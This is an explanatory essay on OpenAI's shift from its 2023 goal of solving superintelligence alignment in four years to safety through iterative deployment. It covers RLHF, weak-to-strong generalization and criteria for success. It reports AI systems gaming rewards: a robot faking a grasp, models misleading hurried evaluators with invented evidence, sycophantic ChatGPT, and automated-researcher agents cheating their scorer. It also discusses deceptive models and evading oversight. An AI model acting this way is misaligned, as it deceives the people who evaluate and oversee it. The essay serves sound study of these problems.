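# OpenAI's shift from solving superintelligence alignment to safety through iterative deployment

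## Alignment, superintelligence and OpenAI's safety plans from 2018 to 2026

In July 2023, OpenAI set out to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). This meant working out how to keep AI systems far more capable than people under human direction. Jan Leike, who led the new team with OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, put the deadline at mid-2027 in an interview that month (AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). By March 2025, OpenAI's approach was to release a system, learn from how it behaved in the world and apply the lessons to the next one, "instead of working backward from hypothetical end states". *How we think about safety and alignment*, which describes this approach, sets no deadline or end point for the work.

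OpenAI's promise to solve superintelligence alignment had a deadline, so anyone could check in mid-2027 whether the company had kept it. Iterative deployment may go well or badly, but it has no stated end date by which to judge it. The stakes had not shrunk in the meantime. OpenAI warned of possible human extinction in 2023 and of an "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" in 2025.

The two approaches overlapped. In February 2023, five months before the promise, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it wanted to deploy successively more powerful systems and gain experience with each, so that the world would have more than one chance to get things right. Learning through deployment was therefore the older idea, and by 2025 OpenAI had dropped the target and its date. In 2026 OpenAI halted training twice over safety, and in November it proposed limits on how far AI should surpass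 people.

### The terms

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, and act on acceptable values when their instructions don't cover a situation. If a coding assistant is told to work on a program until every test passes and it deletes the failing tests, it is misaligned in a small way.

OpenAI's definition of alignment has changed over the years. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called language models misaligned with their users when the output was untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. The 2023 announcement was about getting systems much smarter than people to follow human intent. In 2025 OpenAI counted as misaligned any behaviour out of line with "relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*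 (2026) requires that systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. A model might follow its user's intent perfectly while helping with a fraud, or act on admirable values while resisting correction, so whether someone has "solved alignment" depends partly on which definition they meant.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI roughly as capable as people across most intellectual work, though definitions vary. A single system that could do the desk work of a tax lawyer, a chemist and a translator would qualify. In February 2023, OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Fortune (2024) set a somewhat lower bar, describing AGI as a single system as smart as any person.

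Superintelligence is AI much more capable than people in most domains. It would outdo the best specialists in fields such as medicine, engineering and law, whereas a chess program that beats every grandmaster is good at only one thing. In a footnote to its 2023 announcement, OpenAI explained that it chose the word because it was unsure how fast the technology would develop and preferred to aim at the harder target.

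Deploying a model means putting it to real use, as OpenAI did when it opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. Iterative deployment means releasing a series of increasingly capable systems and using what the developer learns from each one to make the next one safer.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. In a case described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), some staff had limited use of a model built for long-running tasks, which no customer had used. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Training can carry similar risks, since a model may run code or reach the internet while it learns. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow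 as the models become more capable.

### Training from human feedback

Much of the argument over alignment concerns one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for good behaviour, so someone has to specify the reward. In a game, the reward can be the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer or even a tidy backflip.

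Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, learned the formula from people's choices instead. A simulated robot moved about. People watched two clips of it, each a second or two long, and picked the one they liked better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their picks, and the robot trained to earn a high score from the reward model. If R1 and R2 are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the chance that a person prefers the first is

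P(first preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

When two options have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises it to about 73%, and a lead of two to about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these percentages fit the choices people made. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other. The method needed little human time. Google DeepMind (2017), whose researchers wrote the paper with OpenAI's, reported that the robot learned to do a backflip from around 900 human judgements. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the technique to language models, with people ranking written answers. Their evaluators preferred the output of a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

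Training on human feedback requires people only to recognise good behaviour, not to demonstrate it. If they cannot recognise it, the reward model learns what looks good to them, and the system trains on that. OpenAI reported an early instance from the 2017 work, in which a robot that was supposed to pick up an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers were able to fix the problem, by adding visual cues to the scene, because they had noticed it.

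Christiano and colleagues had allowed for human error by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes tend to average out over many comparisons, but the reward model learns the mistakes that people make consistently.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. After the models were trained, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the output, depending on the set-up, but the share that was correct barely rose. In one version of the question-answering task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The question-answering model had learned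 to cherry-pick or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote faulty code that still passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

The experiment doesn't show how large the effect would be in today's products. The models were tiny by current standards, and the judges had a strict time limit. For programming, the researchers also imitated hurried checking by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests. But the mechanism requires only a gap between what people approve and what is correct. The experiment was also an easy case in one respect, because other people, working without a time limit, had supplied the right answers and the full set of tests, so more time would have helped the judges. More time may not help at all when a system is much smarter than its judges, which is why OpenAI concluded in 2023 that its existing alignment techniques would not scale to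 superintelligence.

Approval can also mislead when the judges are competent. In April 2025 OpenAI released a ChatGPT update trained partly on an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI concluded that the changes in the update had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

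Scalable oversight is the general problem of getting a reliable training signal when the supervisor is less capable than the system. Researchers are still studying it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for instance, tests whether a weaker judge labels a stronger model's answers more accurately after reading arguments for and against them.

### What a criterion of success contains

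No one can check whether alignment has been solved without a criterion for success. A usable criterion specifies what must be true of which system, by when, what evidence is required, and who decides whether it has been met.

| Part | Eradicating smallpox | Licensing a new aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | Nobody catches the disease naturally | The design meets the safety rules in force |
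| Of which system | The whole human population | That one design |
| By when | Within ten years of 1967, the campaign's own target | Before it carries paying passengers |
| On what evidence | Two years of active searching without a new case | Flight tests, stress tests and engineering analysis |
| Who judges | An international commission, then the World Health Assembly | The aviation regulator |

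A criterion can leave some of these unspecified, and each omission can lead to a dispute later. For example, if a company announces that it has aligned a superintelligence but nobody agreed beforehand what evidence would count, its staff and its critics could draw opposite conclusions from the same test results. If nobody agreed who would judge the claim, the company will probably judge it itself.

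The two columns of the table describe different kinds of success. Eradication is an end state, in which the problem counts as solved and the work is done. The World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, and countries could stop vaccinating the public against it. An aircraft licence is a gate, a condition that must hold before one particular next step. The regulator's work continues after it approves a design, because the manufacturer's next design has to go through the whole procedure again. Regulators can also ground aircraft they have already approved, as they did around the world with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

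Gates are a reasonable substitute for an end state. Commercial flying became very safe without anyone declaring air safety solved. But passing gates, however many, does not by itself show how much work is left. When OpenAI stopped training in September 2026, it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). This gate concerns the next round of training, and OpenAI expected to have to pause again.

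An endpoint is any recognisable condition at which a period of special risk would count as over. Every end state is an endpoint, but a weaker condition can be one too. For example, health ministries might close their emergency programme against a disease once it is rare and easy to treat, even if a few people still catch it every year.

### Timeline

OpenAI disclosed the first of its two training pauses on August 18, 2026, the date given below. Condon dates the pause itself to July.

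- April 2018: OpenAI publishes its Charter, with a clause about assisting other developers instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development.
- 2019: OpenAI at first withholds its language model GPT-2 over concerns about malicious use, then releases it in stages.
- November 30, 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: OpenAI publishes *Planning for AGI and beyond*.
- July 5, 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team and its four-year goal.
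- May 2024: Sutskever and Leike leave OpenAI, and the Superalignment team comes to an end.
- March 2025: OpenAI publishes *How we think about safety and alignment*.
- August 18, 2026: OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment.
- September 2026: OpenAI pauses the training of its latest models for a second time.
- November 30, 2026: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

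## The 2023 goal: solving superintelligence alignment within four years

OpenAI gave the Superalignment team until July 2027 and pledged the effort 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the day of the announcement. Leike told the AXRP podcast that the secured total included everything OpenAI could already use and everything in its purchase orders. Later purchases did not count, so the pledge would become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power as the company grew. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team never received the promised amount.

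The team had about 20 people, and Leike doubted that it would pass 100 before the deadline, because software would do most of the work. OpenAI aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then run it on vast amounts of compute to "iteratively align superintelligence".

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, explained that last phrase in its newsletter *AISN 14* (2023). The automated researcher would align a somewhat more capable system, which would align a still more capable one, and so on. So the 2023 plan was also iterative, but each round consisted of one AI aligning the next and did not require a public release. The process was meant to end with an aligned superintelligence.

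### The automated researcher and the timetable

Leike expected to hand over work to AI one type of task at a time, rather than replace employees one by one. He assumed that the rest of the industry would automate ordinary machine learning work, such as writing and running experiments. His team would concentrate on questions particular to alignment, such as which experiments would improve human oversight. He wanted AI to do 99% or 99.9% of the work, because the part that people still do limits total output. If people must do 1% of every project, output can grow at most a hundredfold. The team had already tried GPT-4 on alignment research and found that it wasn't smart enough to be of much use.

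Leike's deadline was mid-2027. He wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques could align the automated researcher and to have the researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, leaving a year to use it on superintelligence. He accepted that slow AI progress could delay the researcher, though it would also delay the danger, and that fast progress might leave the team less than four years. In September 2026, ten months before the deadline, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (The Next Web, 2026).

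Leike called the automated researcher a "minimal viable product for alignment". He did not know how to align a superintelligence and thought nobody did. He expected the eventual solution to look quite different from the methods of 2023, and hoped it might include mathematical guarantees about how a system learns. OpenAI had therefore promised a solution it could not yet describe, and planned to build an automated researcher to find it.

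The promise was also narrower than it sounded, and even complete success in 2027 would have left several problems with AI unsolved. Leike described the problem as how to align "one AI system to one set of human values". He left to others the questions of whose values those should be and how a society would choose them fairly. He also left out misuse, the rules for who may run very large training runs, and the possibility that companies together harm everyone else even if each company's AI serves it faithfully.

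### Training signal, validation and stress tests

OpenAI had to align the automated researcher before anyone could rely on it, and set out three steps for doing so.

The plan began with finding a training signal for work that people cannot grade. One source was scalable oversight, which OpenAI hoped to achieve by having AI help people judge AI. In Leike's simplest example, a second model points out a bug in a program. People miss many bugs but can usually confirm one when they are shown it. With that help they can train a better assistant, which helps them judge harder work. The other source was generalization. Developers train a model on easy questions that they can grade, then study whether it also behaves correctly on hard ones. Success would show that people can train a model to do good alignment research even when they cannot check most of it themselves.

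A model might still do well in training for the wrong reasons. Leike worried about an AI that pretends to help while proposing alignment methods that would give AI systems more power. To tell such a model from an honest one, OpenAI planned a validation step with automated searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the network. Leike wanted to keep these checks out of training so that they would give independent evidence.

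Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, was at an early stage. OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, and Leike conceded that most of the explanations weren't very good. He thought that interpretability alone would not solve alignment, and that it might not be needed to solve it.

In the stress tests, the team would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether its methods caught them. It would give these models harmless aims, such as getting a person to say a certain catchphrase. Leike compared this to hiring someone to test a building's security by stealing a fake object. If the methods missed a deliberately misaligned model, finding no problems in the actual automated researcher would be weak evidence that it was aligned. If they caught the model, the team could train it to deceive better and learn how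 good at deception a model has to be to escape detection.

Leike also had a way to measure whether an assistant reports the problems it can detect. Researchers take a good answer and insert a flaw. They train one copy of a model to tell the flawed version from the good one, and ask another copy to write a critique. If the first copy spots 90% of the flaws and the critiques mention only 60%, the 30-point difference, which Leike called the discriminator-critique gap, represents problems the model could have pointed out but didn't. A large gap would be very worrying, but a small one is only somewhat reassuring, because flaws that neither copy detects don't add to the gap. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, raised a related doubt that training might produce models good at finding what looks wrong to people instead of what is wrong. Leike agreed that this was one of the key things to find out.

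### The goal as a criterion of success

OpenAI's goal fills in all five parts of a criterion, some of them loosely.

| Part | The 2023 goal |
|---|---|
| What must be true | AI systems much smarter than people follow human intent |
| Of which system | Superintelligence |
| By when | July 2027 |
| On what evidence | Evidence and arguments that convince experts, with no particular test |
| Who judges | The machine learning and safety community, with no set procedure |

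Superintelligence might not exist by the four-year deadline. In that case, the experts would have to judge a method for aligning it by the method's results on weaker systems.

The last two rows come from a footnote, where OpenAI wrote that solving the problem includes providing "evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and ..." that it has been solved. This was a serious commitment, because it meant that OpenAI, which stood to gain from a favourable verdict, would not be the judge. Leike told AXRP that people easily convince themselves of whatever they have an incentive to believe, and that his team could not properly audit OpenAI because it was part of OpenAI. The word "includes" also makes convincing the experts only one part of solving the problem, so a persuasive case for a false conclusion would not count.

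OpenAI also wrote in the footnote that if it lacked "a very high level of confidence" in its solutions, it hoped its findings would let the company and the community "plan appropriately". Leike accepted that the team would have to tell the public if it reached 2027 without a solution, but OpenAI did not say what it would stop doing in that case.

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist, asked OpenAI for a binding commitment to abandon work on more capable AI if the team missed its four-year deadline. In his critique *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) thought that some restraint of this kind was already strongly implied. He would have welcomed a formal commitment, but worried that it would give OpenAI one more reason to fool itself into thinking the team had succeeded.

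Nearly every expert could accept the evidence by July 2027 and be wrong. The problem would then still be unsolved by OpenAI's wording, but nobody would know it, and developers would build the superintelligence. Mowshowitz feared this far more than an open failure, which would at least teach researchers what does not work. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wished OpenAI had admitted that it would be extremely difficult to tell whether it had succeeded. The plan's main protection against this was its stress tests, which give good evidence about the kinds of misalignment the testers thought to plant but much weaker evidence about any other kind.

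If the automated researcher were trustworthy but a system several generations later were not, OpenAI would have missed its goal, since Leike was explicit that the researcher was only a means of aligning superintelligence. Yet most of the direct evidence in 2027 would concern the researcher. Small risks compound from one generation to the next. If each handover had a hypothetical 95% chance of preserving alignment, and no later generation could repair a loss, all ten of ten handovers would succeed only about 60% of the time.

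Mowshowitz compared the process to a game of telephone. One reader of the critique replied that some researchers expect flaws to be repaired, because an AI that starts out aligned well enough could learn people's values more accurately over time. Researchers cannot tell from tests on the first generation whether flaws will shrink or grow in later ones.

The experts might also stay divided, which is what worried Leike. He imagined a system that is probably aligned, a few specialists who still have doubts, and a company that loses a billion dollars each week it waits. On a strict reading of the footnote, the problem is unsolved until the doubters are convinced. But OpenAI did not say who belongs to the community or how many must agree, so the company could declare the doubters unreasonable. Leike's remedy was to get much better at measuring alignment, which would leave less to disagree about,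 but only if the experts trusted the measurements.

### Objections and replies in 2023

Connor Leahy, who headed the AI safety company Conjecture, thought the plan was circular because an AI that can do alignment research already has human-level intelligence, so its makers must solve alignment before they can safely use it. Leike replied that alignment comes in degrees, and that making a roughly human-level system aligned enough for research is much easier than solving the problem once and for all. Leahy called this a sensible point and asked how OpenAI would keep the system from exceeding human level.

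On AXRP, Leike proposed measuring a model's research ability separately from its dangerous abilities, such as lying consistently or copying itself off the company's computers. The plan depends on the useful abilities arriving before the dangerous ones, and Leike admitted the order is very hard to predict.

Others saw the plan as a way to speed up AI in general. Mowshowitz and the safety researcher Jeffrey Ladish both pointed out that an automated alignment researcher could also work on making AI more capable. Leike answered that companies would automate that work anyway, and that equal help for both fields would benefit alignment more because it had fewer people. This holds if automation adds the same number of virtual researchers to each field, but if it multiplies each field's output by ten, alignment stays just as far behind in proportion. The outcome depends on who gets the compute, so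 much of the argument depended on the 20% pledge.

Leike's optimism also rested on the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. A shopper can recognise a good smartphone without being able to build one. Leike had also cited academic peer review, but Mowshowitz replied that two verdicts on whether to accept a paper agreed only 77% of the time. One verdict in each conflicting pair must be wrong, so at least 11.5% of all verdicts were wrong. Mowshowitz also argued that even if 99% of the work is easy to check, a deceptive system would do its damage in the other 1%. In the 2024 experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, training raised human approval much more than accuracy, which supports Mowshowitz's view.

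Paul Christiano, lead author of the 2017 work on human feedback, took a middle position. He doubted that such methods would scale indefinitely without major new ideas, but thought it very plausible that people could get huge amounts of research out of AI before the risk of a takeover became significant.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, rejected the idea that alignment work could ever be finished. He argued that nobody "solved" the safety of turbojets or cars, because engineers make things reliable by continually refining them. Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agreed that there is no single alignment problem to solve once and for all, and that the goal is to keep avoiding catastrophe as AI grows more powerful. OpenAI came close to this view in 2025. But Cotra also favoured planning ahead, because AI might advance too fast to handle step by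 step. Leike had chosen a short deadline for much the same reason.

In the AXRP interview, Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. A play-money prediction market gave the team a 15% chance of succeeding within four years, which Leike noted could be a much harder question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of superintelligence, asked Leike how the team would know if it was failing. Leike said they would look at progress on each part of the research, how well the alignment of GPT-5 went, and how fast the technology was moving. Mowshowitz thought using GPT-5 as a measure was a fatal mistake, because OpenAI had started the project out of concern that methods that work on current models may fail on much smarter ones. The team needed a way to study weak supervisors and strong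 systems before any superintelligence existed.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

Its main published attempt came in December 2023. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, let a small model stand in for the human supervisor and a large one for the superintelligence. They trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, to see what it could do at its best. Their measure was the performance gap recovered:

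PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right and the ceiling is 90%, a student that gets 75% right has recovered half of the gap, and one that only copies its supervisor has recovered none of it.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much training compute as the smallest.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | With the best method tried |
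|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Often over 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest supervisor | Nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the models were closer in size | Clearly higher, especially for large students |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Roughly 10 to 20 points higher |

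Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting. Burns and colleagues had reasoned that a large model already has most of the relevant knowledge from its earlier training, so the labels only need to bring it out. The gain on language questions came from changing the training to reward the student for confidence in its own answer, even when it contradicted the label. This made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

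The result was weakest on reward modeling, the task closest to alignment, in which a model predicts which answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

Researchers used the chess puzzles for a small test of the plan's iterative idea. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a still larger one, and so on up to the largest. This worked better than having the small model supervise the largest directly. In preliminary runs, though, it helped only a little on language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

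The experiment differed from the real problem in two ways that probably made the results look better. A superintelligence trained on human writing may be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so at copying them, whereas nobody had trained GPT-4 to imitate smaller models. The large models had also been trained on many human-level answers before the experiment, and no similar collection of superhuman answers exists. Calculating the measure also requires correct answers, which people will not have for questions beyond their ability.

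Burns and colleagues, who included Leike and Sutskever, also asked what would convince them that they had solved superalignment. They did not claim a complete answer, but they expected to need more realistic experiments, methods that scale, and an understanding of when and why those methods work, since strong benchmark scores alone would not justify enough trust. Five months into the four years, the team had not settled what evidence would satisfy its own members.

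Later researchers explained part of the effect and found more of its limits. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. It attributes the main limits to the supervisor's quality and the training objective. It also warns that too much training on weak labels makes the student fit their errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) replicated an earlier finding that weak supervision can make a strong model worse at reasoning.

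*Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) looked at failures in areas where the weak model gives no useful signal. It identified a possible early warning sign but did not show that acting on it reduces the failures.

Other work changed what the weak model contributes. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), the strong model uses weak labels only where it needs them. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answers instead of supplying labels. The strong model then learns to answer without the criticism as it would with it.

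By 2026 Leike was working with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and was helping to use automated researchers on this same problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al., 2026), two people first spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a set of chat preferences, and their best result recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. They reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

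The agents could submit their predictions as often as they liked to a scoring service that held the correct answers, an advantage nobody would have with a superintelligence. They also found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was often right, which made the weak supervisor unnecessary.

The student in these experiments was a small model with four billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspected they had not drawn out enough of what the larger model could do. Wen, Qiu and colleagues concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having ideas to designing evaluations that automated researchers can't game.

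A follow-up, *Automated alignment researchers* (August 2026), tasked agents with directly reducing failures such as deception. The agents' best method against deception still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Even so, Anthropic described measuring the success of alignment research as "enormously challenging" in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (2026).

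## The 2025 account: safety through iterative deployment

OpenAI published *How we think about safety and alignment* in March 2025, ten months after its Superalignment team was disbanded and 28 months before its four-year deadline for solving superintelligence alignment. The document mentions neither the team nor the deadline. OpenAI presented it as a snapshot of its current thinking and focused it on a change in its view of how AGI will arrive.

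OpenAI wrote that it used to expect a discontinuous moment when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could only practice for the moment by treating today's weak systems with far more caution than they seemed to need. OpenAI now held a continuous view, in which the first AGI is one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. It therefore argued that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

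The argument for iterative deployment is that some risks appear only when many people use a system for their own purposes, and no laboratory can anticipate all of them. It is better to meet those risks while systems are fairly weak and mistakes do less harm. The developer can then apply what it learns to the next system, while the public gets used to the current one. A company that keeps a model to itself avoids whatever harm the model would do, but knows less when it builds the next one. This assumes that lessons from one system still apply to its successor, which critics of the continuous view dispute.

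Continuous progress can still be fast. A capability that doubled every month would grow 64-fold in six months without ever jumping. OpenAI spent longer than that making GPT-4 safer before releasing it, according to its *Our approach to AI safety* (2023).

OpenAI used the release of ChatGPT to illustrate the two views. It wrote that people who expected a sudden jump thought the release was bad for AGI safety, while people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Mowshowitz thought this missed the main effects, which were that spending on AI surged and OpenAI became a product company. Those effects may have been good or bad, but they have little to do with whether progress is continuous. A release can teach a developer a lot about safety while also leaving everyone less time to apply what the developer learned.

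OpenAI also rejected working backward from "hypothetical end states", arguing that nobody can predict every challenge in alignment from theory alone. Leike had drawn up his 2023 timetable by working backward, which lets a team see when it is behind schedule.

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quoted Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, who found it strange to rely less on theory when developers could use every tool they have. OpenAI's wording was milder than Trager's reading. The company promised to learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles", and hoped that future AI would make formal verification (proving mathematically that software does what it should) practical.

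### The five principles and the hedges

OpenAI listed five principles:

- Embracing uncertainty: treat safety as a science and learn from deployment as well as theory.
- Defence in depth: stack several safeguards, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.
- Methods that scale: look for alignment methods that work better as models become more capable.
- Human control: keep people able to direct, supervise and deactivate AI systems, within bounds that society sets.
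- Community effort: share safety research and work with other companies, outside researchers and governments.

Defence in depth departs most from OpenAI's language of 2023, because OpenAI thought it likely that no single intervention would be "the 'solution'" for safe AI. Layering safeguards helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous failure in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss only one in a thousand, but if the same failures get past every safeguard because a model has learned to evade them all, they still miss one in ten.

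The search for methods that scale keeps the most from the Superalignment plan. OpenAI cited AI-written critiques that help people notice flaws, and work in which o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, used that reasoning to improve its own alignment. In 2025 OpenAI was still working on superintelligence alignment and still believed that more intelligent AI could help achieve it, but it admitted that this was "not yet proven" and that evidence from stronger systems might change its approach.

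OpenAI also warned against assuming "alignment by default", meaning that current training methods will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. It called insights from earlier models or different training methods "useful but not definitive" for future models. This is a large concession, because the case for learning through deployment depends on those insights.

OpenAI did not promise to release every model, because it expected that some would pose unacceptable risks even relative to their benefits. It would probably test such a model in a secure setting, and might then restrict it to trusted users or release only tools and technologies that the model had developed. For example, a company might publish the design of a new drug but not release the model that designed it. The public would get some of the benefit, but without public use of the model to learn from, iterative deployment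 would lose its main source of evidence when the risks were highest.

### What counts as iterative deployment

OpenAI (2024), in a comment to the NTIA, a US government agency, defined iterative deployment as "gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands" while helping society to adjust. For this to improve safety, the developer has to release a system, watch how people use it and how it fails, change its training, tests or safeguards in response, and then release a more capable system with those changes in place.

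Society's adjustment is a separate benefit. A release might teach the developer nothing new and still give schools a year to rethink their exams.

OpenAI learned about the risks of GPT-3 by deploying it. In June 2020 it opened the model to outside developers through an API, which let their programs use a model running on OpenAI's computers. The company had prepared mainly for misuse such as political disinformation. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that it then stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-played racist fantasies. OpenAI had also capped the length of the model's output because it expected long misleading texts to be the danger. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules, and the company came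 to think that short posts might be the greater risk.

In this case, deployment corrected two mistaken expectations, and OpenAI concluded that it had learned far more than it could have from research alone. But these lessons were about people misusing a model, so they are weaker evidence about the danger that worried Leike in 2023, a model that only pretends to help.

A staged release is narrower than iterative deployment, which continues from one model to the next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes during 2019, smallest first, and used the time between releases to look for problems. The forum post *Staged release* points out that the term "staged release" has become vaguer now that developers offer many models only through an API. It generally means starting with limited access and widening it. A company can deploy iteratively whether it stages each release or gives everyone access to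 each model on the first day.

Ordinary product updates also differ from iterative deployment because their purpose may be unrelated to safety. A company might make a chatbot faster or cheaper and learn nothing about its risks. The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025 began as a product update and contributed to iterative deployment only because OpenAI investigated what had gone wrong.

Iterative deployment does not itself set conditions that a model must meet before release, so the developer has to add them. In 2024 OpenAI described doing this through its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to measured levels of dangerous capability. The company would not deploy a model rated High or Critical in risk unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extended the idea to conditions for continuing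 a training run. Mowshowitz thought iterative deployment could be great, but only if developers used it partly to work out when to stop.

How a developer releases a model also determines whether it can act on what it learns. With Microsoft's help, OpenAI disrupted state-backed hackers who were using its models through its services. It told the NTIA that this would have been impossible if it had published the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, because the hackers could have run the models on their own machines. Mowshowitz drew the same distinction between open and closed iterative deployment, and thought developers could responsibly move much faster with closed deployment.

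### The 2025 account as a criterion of success

The five parts of a criterion give different results for a single release and for the alignment problem as a whole.

| Part | For the next release | For the alignment problem as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | The risks are acceptable relative to the benefits | AI acts in accordance with human values and people stay in control, with no stated threshold |
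| Of which system | The next one | Every future system, with no last one |
| By when | Before release, with further checks afterwards | Empty |
| On what evidence | Evaluations, outside testing and experience with earlier models | The same evidence, with no finding that would settle the question |
| Who judges | OpenAI, guided by its Preparedness Framework | Empty |

In 2025, OpenAI invited outside testing and disagreement, but it no longer committed to convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had solved superintelligence alignment. It still aimed for AI that acts on human values and stays under human control, though it did not specify how reliably a system must act on those values or how much control people must keep.

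Without a threshold, OpenAI could not tell whether the work was nearly finished, even if the number of serious incidents halved with every release. OpenAI was willing to change its approach in response to evidence but named no result that would make it do so, which makes the 2025 approach hard to refute.

### How new the approach was

OpenAI had held most of these views for at least two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, called the first AGI "just a point along the continuum of intelligence". OpenAI wanted a "tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration", and argued that a gradual transition would let people adapt and governments regulate while the stakes were fairly low. Five months later, despite believing that progress would be continuous, it set solving superintelligence alignment as an end state.

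In its 2023 plan, OpenAI also wrote that the balance between the upsides and downsides of deployment "could shift", for instance if releases empowered malicious actors or accelerated an unsafe race, and that it would then significantly change its plans. It thought independent review before training might become important, and that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run. The 2025 statement includes options for restricting releases if the risk is unacceptable, but no proposal to limit the growth of computing power.

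The 2022 report on GPT-3 had already described the practice as "continuous iteration", which meant starting with few users, studying pilots and reviewing incidents. Leike, who co-wrote the report, was leading the Superalignment team a year later. OpenAI also had a financial motive. When it released GPT-3 through its API in 2020, one reason it gave was that selling access would help pay for research, including safety research.

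OpenAI was pursuing both approaches when it announced Superalignment. It described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of models like ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI still listed scalable oversight among its methods, but it had dropped the goal of solving superintelligence alignment.

### The dispute over GPT-2

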